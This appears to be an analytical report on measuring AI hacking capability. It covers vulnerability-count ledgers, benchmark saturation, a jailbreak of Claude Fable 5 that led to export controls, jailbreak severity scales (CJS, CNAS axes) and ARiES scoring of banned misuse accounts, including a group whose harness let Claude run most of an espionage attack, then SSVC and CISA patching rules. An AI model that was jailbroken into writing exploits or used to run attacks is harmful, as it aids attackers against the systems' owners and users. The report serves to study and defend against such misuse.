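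Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was slow to report them. Even under Anthropic's definition, the duplicates are a problem for anyone who uses the count to judge the model, since they make up more than a fifth of the ledger. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November after finding so many duplicates.

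Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *Glasswing* that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and some rests on a misreading. Cornelißen also notes that outsiders can see only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without announcing who found them.

VulnCheck's stronger evidence concerns false alarms. Anthropic reports that the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from a new Anthropic scanning service. They decided 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the service leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's 94.2% also includes flaws that others had already reported and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

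Neither the number of flaws a model finds nor the number that get fixed measures its ability. The number found depends on how much code the model searched and how much computing power it used, and the number fixed depends on how much time maintainers have. A model that finds 2,000 flaws in 1,000 projects averages two per project, while one that finds 500 in 100 similar projects averages five.

Counts don't measure danger either. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and treats this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. But Anthropic reported these flaws so that maintainers could fix them, and early fixes would also keep exploitation low. Anthropic (2026) says that Glasswing's many discoveries have not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

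### Who decides which flaws are severe

Claims about a model's ability are often based on the number of flaws rated high or critical, so they also depend on who rated the flaws. Anthropic's ledger can contain three ratings for one flaw, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer.

In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic had reported on an earlier sample in May, in which outside firms assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical and confirmed 1,094 of them (62.4%) as high or critical.

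These samples are not random, because maintainers' ratings are mostly available for flaws with published advisories and Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings. A maintainer might also underrate a flaw in their own project. But a company that uses its model's ratings to show how capable the model is relies partly on the model's assessment of its own work.

The ledger doesn't include CVSS vectors, an omission Garrity complained about in June in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. With the vectors, readers could see whether Claude had overrated the damage or the ease of attack, or had used a different standard. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. It could do the same in its headline counts and give a separate total for flaws that no maintainer has rated.

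### When tests become too easy

A fixed set of tests avoids many of the problems with counting flaws, but only while some of the tests remain difficult. A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the company's AI agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the company considered these tests "useless".

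Saturation distorts rankings partly because it leaves only small differences between scores, which may be due to chance. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 98% will usually score between 95 and 100. If one model scores 97 and another 99, a second run could easily reverse their order. Saturation can also hide large differences in ability, since the same two models might score 10 and 60 on harder tasks.

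Second, saturation changes how much each test counts in an average. If an index averages two tests and every leading model scores about 98 on the first, the second almost entirely determines their order, even though the formula gives each test half the weight. A test that is too hard has the same effect, because nearly every model scores zero.

The flaw-finding half of the Cyber Weapon Index seems to have both problems. Booz Allen reports that models of all kinds scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, while nine leading models scored zero on the real one. It adds that only Anthropic's leading models identified the real flaw, and only Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web notes that Booz Allen doesn't reconcile these statements. It is also unclear why eight of the 18 models scored 0 on this half if the planted flaw was so easy.

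### Testing models on real systems

Evaluators are responding with tests on real software and devices. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* presents a set of challenges involving phones, routers, databases and other systems with their normal defences. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Each challenge fixes three things:

- The environment, such as a particular phone with certain apps installed.
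- The objective, such as reading a protected file.
- The configuration, which includes the model's starting access, tools, information, and time or token budget.

A model proves that it reached the objective by recovering a hidden value that it could not get any other way. It may use any route, including one that Irregular didn't expect. This design keeps the realism of searching for flaws in public software, but gives every model the same system and goal. By contrast, a count of flaws discovered in public software also depends on luck and on which software people chose to search.

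Irregular also records partial progress. For example, a web browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are on a phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits. A test that recorded only complete success would give this model the same result as one that found nothing.

The difficulty of these challenges is hard to score because SOLVE requires a known solution, and nobody has one. Before the test, Irregular predicts a difficulty band from factors such as the quality of the defences and how closely researchers have already examined the code. It then revises its assessment based on the methods the models used. If every model fails, the challenge may be very hard or it may be impossible to solve, so Irregular judges a model on the whole set of challenges instead of any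 single one.

Real systems also make it harder to compare models over time. Once someone publishes a flaw, a model may be able to look it up or may have been trained on it, so a challenge can become easier even if Irregular keeps the software unchanged. Irregular warns that results from June and September are not comparable, even on the same version of the test. To measure progress, Irregular would have to rerun older models alongside each new one. Booz Allen's test with a real flaw will have the same problem if details of the flaw become public.

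## Scoring jailbreaks and misuse by how much they help attackers

The Cyber Weapon Index rates what a model can do. But an attacker may gain little from a capable model if other tools already do the same job. In June and July 2026, Anthropic published two schemes that rate how much its models help attackers. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) applies to jailbreaks, and the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) applies to accounts that misused the models.

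### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with the other tools available, which are the baseline. One simple measure of uplift is the attacker's chance of success with the model minus the chance with the baseline tools. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Success with other tools | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 11% | 10 points |
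| Expert | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| The same expert, after a rival releases an equally good model | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The model is equally capable in all three rows, so an uplift figure means little without a description of the attacker, the baseline and the date.

Success rates also miss some kinds of help. An expert who would have succeeded anyway may now finish in a day instead of a month. CSIS recommends that evaluators state which bottleneck the model removes, how it changes the attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and what people still have to do. Evaluators should also consider whether the same ability helps defenders.

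### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen when there is no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), this was the first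 time the government had used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

CNAS quotes Anthropic calling the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while officials stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions could be true, because one is about how many tasks the jailbreak worked on and the other is about who reported it, but neither covers how much the jailbreak would help an attacker.

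Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But the post doesn't include success rates or explain how much the testers told each model, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find when someone has pointed out where to look.

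The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after nearly three weeks without it. The model returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic concluded that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to deal with first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. In a footnote, Anthropic (2026) gives CVSS as an example of such a standard in another area of security. Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, who also plan a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks, Fortune (2026) reports.

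### How Cyber Jailbreak Severity works

Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they can't eliminate them. In June 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains.

Anthropic's draft scale has four axes:

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
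|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
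| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about hacking skill, whereas ease of weaponization is about skill at using language models. A jailbreak that gives experts valuable help but takes great effort to use would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model produces ten exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still needs that expertise.

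The scorer rates the capability gain from 0 to 4, and a 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (None, also called Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). The scorer can raise that level but not lower it.

A scorer might raise the level because the developer can't quickly block the technique, or because the technique is more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak. A single output can also be enough to raise the level, such as the details of a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

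Mitchell (2026) reports examples from the draft in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while an SQL injection like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

The rule against lowering a level makes sense if only underrating a jailbreak does harm. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that overrating one can be harmful too. Defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else, and the new filter still interferes with some of their ordinary work.

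### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, widely used logging software, that lets an attacker run code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021 and has a CVSS base score of 10.0. Anthropic uses it to show how a CJS level depends on the date.

Suppose a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak therefore gets CJS-0, even though the model's output and the flaw's CVSS base score of 10.0 are the same in both cases.

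This is a sensible way to decide whether to fix a single jailbreak, since blocking an output that anyone can get elsewhere protects almost nobody. But it means a CJS level can go out of date even if the model and the technique don't change. Anyone who publishes a level should include the date and the tools used for comparison.

The baseline has moved since Anthropic published the draft. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

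A jailbreak that only brought Claude up to GLM-5.3's level would now provide little or no capability gain. More attackers have that level of ability than before, so the average CJS level could fall while the danger from AI hacking rises.

The choice of baseline can also leave a problem that no single company has a reason to fix. Suppose attackers have jailbroken three companies' models, and each model can now write the same dangerous exploit. If the baseline for each jailbreak includes the other two, all three have a capability gain of 0 and get CJS-0. Fixing one would achieve nothing, but fixing all three would take the exploit away from the attackers. Scorers could guard against this by also calculating a level without other jailbroken models in the baseline.

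Defenders' tools also change. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that today's advanced capability may become "commonplace defensive practice". Once defenders routinely search their own code with AI, a jailbreak that helps attackers find the same flaws is less useful, even if they have no other way to find them.

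### When adding the four scores works

CJS adds scores from ordered scales. This can be justified if each extra point, on any axis, multiplies the harm by the same factor. If that factor is 3, for example, the harm is proportional to 3<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* is the sum of the scores. Jailbreaks with the same sum are then equally harmful, and a higher sum always means more harm. This also fits Anthropic's intention that each level be several times as serious as the one below. With a factor of 3 and two points per level, each level would be nine times as serious as the last.

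The sum can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order if a point on one axis is worth more than a point on another. The table compares two invented jailbreaks. It lists their scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, in that order, and gives harm in arbitrary units.

| | Jailbreak J (4, 1, 1, 1) | Jailbreak K (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 8 |
| Harm if every point multiplies it by 3 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
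| Harm if a point of capability gain multiplies it by 10 and any other point by 2 | 80,000 | 6,400 |

In the last row, J is 12.5 times as harmful as K, but its sum is lower. The factors don't have to be that far apart for this to happen. If each of the other points doubles the harm, J is worse than K whenever a point of capability gain multiplies the harm by more than about 2.8.

If sums of 7 and 8 belong to the same level, the published results for J and K would be equal. Larger gaps between sums can also be misleading. With the factors in the last row, a jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else would have half of K's sum but cause more harm, at 10,000 units.

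The rule that lets scorers raise a level may be meant for such cases. Anthropic says a single dangerous output can justify a higher level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. But if scorers often have to correct the sum this way, it would be better to give capability gain more weight.

Anthropic offers no evidence that a point is worth the same on every axis. To check this, it could borrow a method from NIST's test of the CVSS formula and ask experts to compare pairs of jailbreaks without seeing their scores. If the experts consistently ranked jailbreak J above jailbreak K, the weights would need to change.

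The special treatment of zero capability gain is easier to defend. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm, however broad, easy or well known it is. The scale needs a separate rule for this case because, when each point multiplies harm, adding a score of 0 leaves the harm from the other axes unchanged.

### Criticism of CJS and alternatives to it

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four criteria "a solid foundation" but objects that they don't account for where a model is used. Someone who jailbreaks a customer-service chatbot may get only some forbidden text, but the same technique could do much more damage to a company whose model controls its live computer systems.

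CJS has no equivalent of the CVSS environmental metrics, which let organisations adjust a score for their own systems. Anthropic has a reason to leave them out, because it has to decide whether to block a technique for all its customers at once. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations wouldn't make these adjustments anyway, as most never did with CVSS.

Another objection is that AI companies would be scoring their own models. Anthropic's own June tests imply a capability gain of 0 for the Amazon jailbreak, so it would have been rated CJS-0. That rating might have been correct, but Anthropic had the most to gain from it. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to set up a process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on other developers' models and judging its severity.

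CNAS also proposes its own four axes, without a formula to combine them:

| CNAS axis | What it covers | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or an AI agent's extended work | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the output is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
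| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability |

Depth is a useful axis to add. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer helps an attacker less than one that keeps working while an agent spends hours breaking into a network. A CJS scorer might count this under capability gain, but a separate axis would make sure that every scorer considers it.

Discoverability is hard to score for a different reason, which is that it depends on what the person who found the jailbreak does next. A technique that was hard to find scores 0 while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets the maximum score if the researcher publishes it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. A company with a poor reporting system could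 therefore end up with jailbreaks that score as more severe on its own scale. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Evaluators could measure some of this in money instead of points. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. It found that jailbreaking two leading models this way cost less than $300 each.

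Resilient Cyber's worst case is a set of incompatible scales from different companies and regulators, like the vulnerability ratings that CVSS replaced. The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body to take over the work, and suggests OWASP's AIVSS project, which he or she helped found. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four in CJS, so the industry may be starting to agree on what to measure, even if several scales remain.

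### How ARiES scores misuse

ARiES rates accounts instead of techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein used it in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) to score 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking. They also matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use.

The score is the sum of three components:

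| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the user's intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

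"Vulnerability" here doesn't mean a software flaw. Interfaces that let a user automate work, such as the coding tool Claude Code, get the most points. Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. The total places each account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

### Why ARiES adds instead of multiplying

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add them because a zero for any component would reduce the whole product to zero. They give two examples:

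- An inexperienced user with no bad intentions experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplication would give no risk, because the intent is zero.
- A user openly wants to cause harm and develops working malicious software, but investigators have found no victim. Multiplication would again give no risk, because there has been no impact.

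Anthropic would want to know about both. But the second example is weaker than it looks, because the impact component includes potential consequences. Working malicious software should get some points for impact even before anyone uses it, so multiplying the components wouldn't give zero.

The next table compares the two methods for three invented accounts. The last column shows the product of each account's shares of the available points, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

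| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account P | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Account Q | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 9 |
| Account R | 35 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 2 |

The sum is more useful for deciding which accounts investigators should look at first, because it ranks P highest. P is a determined attacker whom the model could help a great deal and who may soon find a victim.

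The sum does worse with Q and R. It gives them the same score, even though R is a skilled criminal who got little from the model and Q got more help. An account can therefore get a fairly high "enablement" score when AI enabled very little. CJS avoids this by stopping when the capability gain is zero, but ARiES has no such rule.

ARiES also has no baseline for what attackers could do without the model. Guru and colleagues write about which users get the most "uplift", but the vulnerability component covers what the model can contribute to an attack rather than what it adds to the attacker's other tools. A high score may therefore reflect help that was freely available elsewhere.

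### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of the accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

Users' requests changed in a way that fits this explanation. Requests related to developing tools fell by 12%, while those related to finding accounts on a network rose by 8.9%. An attacker usually needs help finding accounts only after getting into the network. The typical user account used 16 techniques in each half, so the rise in scores didn't come from users trying more techniques.

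But other causes probably contributed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic got better at detecting threats. They also included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, so the sample may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone all attackers who use AI. Claude also became more capable during the year. Because the vulnerability component covers what the model can do, a user who made the same request in both halves of the year could have scored higher in the second.

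The percentages also make the change look larger than average scores would. The mean over the whole year was 46.8. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would move the share from 33% to 56%. That would still be a real change, but many accounts would have moved from just below the medium cut-off to just above it.

The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points. But Guru and colleagues note that their scoring gives activities such as lateral movement the highest risk weight, so the formula may explain part of the link.

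One account scored the maximum of 100. It belonged to GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The group was dangerous because it had built a harness that let Claude carry out most of the attack by itself. A score based on the number of techniques would not have reflected this danger, because the group used 30 techniques, dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

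This is only weak evidence for ARiES. Anthropic had already investigated the campaign and knew that it had succeeded against government targets, and the impact component gives points for such results. The case doesn't show that ARiES would have picked out the group beforehand. Because 100 is the maximum score, ARiES also couldn't rank a worse attacker any higher.

### The sensitivity test

To check whether the ranking depends too much on technical skill, Guru and colleagues removed that item from the score and ranked all 832 accounts again. The top six stayed in the same order, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.96. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

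The 0.96 correlation means that Claude's grades for users' skill could be wrong without changing the ranking much. It isn't evidence that the score measures risk, because removing one of a total's many parts usually changes the total little. If a score were the sum of ten unrelated random numbers that varied equally, removing one would still leave a correlation of about 0.95 with the original.

The test also didn't address the more important design choices. Guru and colleagues could change the 35, 35 and 30 points for the three components, or rank the accounts by the product of the components instead of the sum. They could also have two teams of investigators score the same accounts separately. If the same accounts stayed near the top each time, Anthropic would have better reason to investigate those first.

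### A risk score that doesn't predict attacks

ARiES scores measure how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues state that they are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". But the scheme has "risk" in its name, and its tiers run from low to critical, like the CVSS bands.

With these labels, ARiES is even easier to read as a measure of risk than CVSS is. A reader who learns that 56% of accounts were "medium risk or higher" could reasonably take the figure as evidence about the chance of a successful attack. Calling ARiES a priority score would describe its actual use, which is helping defenders decide which cases need attention.

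If Anthropic wants to keep the word "risk", it could check whether users of higher-scoring accounts more often went on to harm someone. It would have to leave out the impact component, which already includes any known harm, and score accounts using only what investigators knew before the outcome.

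## Levels that trigger a decision

With a score such as CJS or ARiES, someone still has to decide what to do about each value. A severity of 9.8, for example, leads to an action only if somebody adds a rule for it. A decision category, such as "patch within three days", is a label that stands for an action instead of an amount.

AI companies' capability thresholds are decision categories too, because companies have promised to apply stronger safeguards when they find that a model has reached one. The security field already has a system built around such categories, called SSVC, which Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon proposed in 2019 as an alternative to CVSS.

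### How SSVC works

In version 2, from 2021, Spring and colleagues set six requirements for a system that ranks work on vulnerabilities:

- Its outputs are decisions.
- It gives different recommendations to different groups of users, but the number of groups stays manageable.
- Its inputs are qualitative.
- Its outputs are qualitative too, with no unjustified switch to numbers along the way.
- Its designers explain openly how they built it.
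- An interested person who isn't an expert can follow how it reached a result.

They checked eight methods against this list, including neural networks and formal logic. Only decision trees met all six requirements, and CVSS met only the one for qualitative inputs. The comparison was informal, and they had written the requirements themselves. They wanted a method that was good enough, not necessarily the best one.

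A decision tree is a series of questions in which each combination of answers leads to an outcome. SSVC has separate trees for suppliers, who write patches; deployers, who apply them; and coordinators such as CERT/CC, who pass reports between the other two. The current supplier and deployer trees are in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* and *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*.

| Question | Possible answers | Who answers it |
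|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, public proof of concept, active | Both |
| Can attackers automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? | No, yes | Both |
| How much does one successful attack gain? | Little (a personal phone), a lot (a database server) | Suppliers |
| How much control does an attacker get over the software? | Partial, total | Suppliers |
| Could the flaw harm the public? | Minimal, significant | Suppliers |
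| How easily can an attacker reach the system? | Small, controlled or open exposure | Deployers |
| How badly could an attack harm people or the organisation's mission? | Low, medium, high, very high | Deployers |

Suppliers combine the second and third answers into a single rating called utility, from "laborious" to "super effective". Both trees have the same four outcomes:

- Defer: do nothing for now.
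- Scheduled: deal with the flaw during regular maintenance.
- Out-of-cycle: act sooner than usual. A supplier takes staff off other projects, and a deployer applies the patch at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- Immediate: use all available resources. A deployer may have to stop normal operations.

In the supplier tree, 13 of the 36 combinations of answers lead to "immediate", compared with only three of 72 in the deployer tree. Some difference makes sense, because nobody can apply a patch until the supplier has written it, and one patch can protect every customer.

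### An insulin pump, step by step

CVE-2018-14781 affects certain Medtronic insulin pumps that work with a remote control. If two optional settings are on, an attacker can record the remote's signal and replay it to make the pump deliver insulin the patient didn't ask for. The flaw's CVSS base score is 5.3, or Medium.

Spring and colleagues worked through the flaw from the point of view of an imaginary hospital that gives these pumps to patients:

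1. Exploitation. The analyst finds no reported attacks and no ready-made exploit code. But recording and replaying a signal is a standard technique that free tools support, so the answer is "proof of concept".
2. Exposure. An attacker nearly always has to be close to the patient, so the answer is "small". A phone app that connects to the pump might allow attacks from further away, which would make it "controlled", but few of the hospital's patients have installed the app.
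3. Mission impact. The hospital could no longer be sure that its devices do no harm, which is one of its essential functions. Surgery and emergency care would continue. The answer is that one essential function fails, not the whole mission.
4. Safety impact. A badly wrong dose can kill within hours, but emergency treatment could plausibly prevent the death. The answer is "hazardous", the second-highest of five levels.

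The outcome is "out-of-cycle", so the hospital should act sooner than its usual patching schedule. A flaw in the finance program Sage XRT Treasury scored 8.8 on CVSS, but its outcome was "scheduled". A company that patched by CVSS score would have handled the two flaws in the opposite order.

This example used the first version of the deployer tree. In the current version, a flaw with a public proof of concept and small exposure never gets a higher priority than "scheduled", even if it could kill people. The hospital would now wait for regular maintenance, although under the supplier tree the manufacturer should still write a patch out-of-cycle. As with Heartbleed's CVSS score, the hospital's result changed only because the system was revised.

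The rows responsible are at least easy to find and argue about. CERT/CC offers the trees as examples, and a hospital that disagrees with an outcome can change it for its own use.

### Testing whether analysts agree

Before publishing the first version, Spring and colleagues tested whether analysts would agree, which the designers of CVSS had not done. Six analysts assessed nine vulnerabilities, once as the supplier and once as the deployer. They all worked from the same written descriptions, so any differences came from judgement, not from how well they had searched for information.

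The results use Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people.

| Question or result | Kappa | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.81 | 1 step out of 2 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 | 1 step out of 1 |
| Exposure | 0.48 | 1 step out of 2 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 0.26 | 1 step out of 1 |
| Mission impact | 0.15 | 2 steps out of 4 |
| Safety impact | 0.12 | 2 steps out of 4 |
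| Supplier's outcome | 0.23 | 1 step out of 3 |
| Deployer's outcome | 0.30 | 2 steps out of 3 |

Analysts agreed well on facts they could look up, such as whether exploit code existed, but much less on how much harm would follow. For at least one flaw, two analysts in the deployer's role ended up two steps apart, the distance from "scheduled" to "immediate".

Kappa somewhat understates agreement on the harm questions, since it counts neighbouring answers as complete disagreement and these questions had the most options. But other features of the test probably raised the agreement figures. Five of the six analysts had helped to write SSVC. They also met to discuss their differences, and could change their answers, before anyone calculated the figures.

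Spring and colleagues called the results encouraging but not conclusive. They made about ten changes, including dropping the question about the product's value to its supplier, but did not retest the revised version. The pilot shows where SSVC was unclear in 2019, but gives little reason to think two hospitals would reach the same decision today.

### Objections to SSVC

SSVC does no arithmetic, but its designers still had to decide how much each answer matters. The supplier tree rates a flaw with a public proof of concept, "efficient" utility, partial technical impact and minimal public safety impact as "scheduled". Raising technical impact to "total" makes it "out-of-cycle", while raising public safety impact to "significant" instead makes it "immediate". Public safety impact therefore has more weight than technical impact in this case, although the tree lists no weights.

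CERT/CC acknowledges in its guidance on adapting the trees that the outcomes express how much risk a team will accept, and that two teams may reasonably assign different outcomes to the same answers. A team can also change one row in a table of outcomes without affecting the others, whereas changing a weight in the CVSS formula changes the scores of thousands of flaws.

The outputs are also coarse. In the deployer tree, 42 of the 72 combinations lead to "scheduled", so the tree doesn't show a company with 300 scheduled patches which to apply first. Spring and colleagues suggest breaking ties with the supplier's priority for the flaw, if the supplier has published one. EPSS scores could also break ties. CVSS scores can tie too.

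The third objection is the amount of local work. To answer the questions about exposure and mission, an organisation has to know what systems it has, how they connect and what they are for. Many organisations don't know this. But most of the answers depend on the system rather than the flaw, so staff can reuse them when a new flaw appears.

For organisations without this information, SSVC provides cautious defaults. Unknown exposure counts as open, and an attack that might be automatable counts as automatable. But if a proper search finds no exploit, the analyst answers "none". A flaw with all the default answers is classed as "scheduled". CVSS is more cautious, since it assumes a working exploit when users leave its threat metric blank.

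SSVC also leaves out the risk that a patch will break something. Spring and colleagues treat its outcomes as a guide to how urgently an organisation should consider a flaw. After considering it, the organisation may still decide that patching would cost too much.

### Federal deadlines based on severity

US civilian agencies have worked under both kinds of rule. CISA can issue binding operational directives, which these agencies must obey. *BOD 19-02*, from 2019, covered internet-facing systems. It gave agencies 15 days to fix a flaw that CVSS rated critical and 30 days to fix one rated high, counted from when CISA's scans first detected it.

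This was a severity cut-off like the payment card rule, but CISA chose the systems better, taking some account of exposure by limiting the rule to internet-facing systems. It did not consider whether attackers were using a flaw, and it gave no order of priority within each band. CISA later conceded in its guidance on the directive that base scores alone are "insufficient to drive prioritization".

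### Deadlines based on known exploitation

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from 2021, created the KEV catalogue and set deadlines for fixing the flaws in it. Agencies normally had two weeks, or six months if a flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. The rule covered internal systems as well as internet-facing ones.

CISA gave two main reasons. Attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, so agencies were spending time on thousands of flaws that attackers might never use. Attackers also chain lower-scoring flaws together, using one to get in and another to gain more control, so a severity cut-off can miss every flaw in the chain.

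This rule's weakness is that it reacts to attacks that have already happened. By CISA's figures, attackers had used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days. An agency that met a two-week deadline could still patch too late. The directive also left BOD 19-02 in force, so agencies had to follow both.

### The directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a third directive, BOD 26-04, to bring the two sets of rules together. It revoked both earlier directives, as ExecutiveGov reports. The new one is a version of SSVC with four yes-or-no questions:

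- Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would they gain total control, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations. An asterisk means the agency must also check whether an intruder has already got in.

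| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days* |

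Jonathan Spring is now a senior technical adviser at CISA, and the directive's questions fit the results of the SSVC pilot. The directive keeps exploitation and technical impact, on which analysts agreed most, and reduces exposure to a yes-or-no question. It drops mission and safety impact, on which they agreed least. These choices should make agencies' answers more consistent, but the table sets the same deadline for a system that keeps people alive as for one that hosts press releases.

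The two invented flaws from earlier show how the rules differ. Attackers have ignored flaw A (9.8) but are already using flaw B (6.5), and both are on internet-facing servers. Suppose B is in the KEV catalogue, and attackers can automate an attack on A but not on B, because exploiting B requires a user account.

| Rule | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 19-02 (severity) | 15 days | No deadline |
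| BOD 22-01 (known exploitation) | No deadline | 2 weeks |
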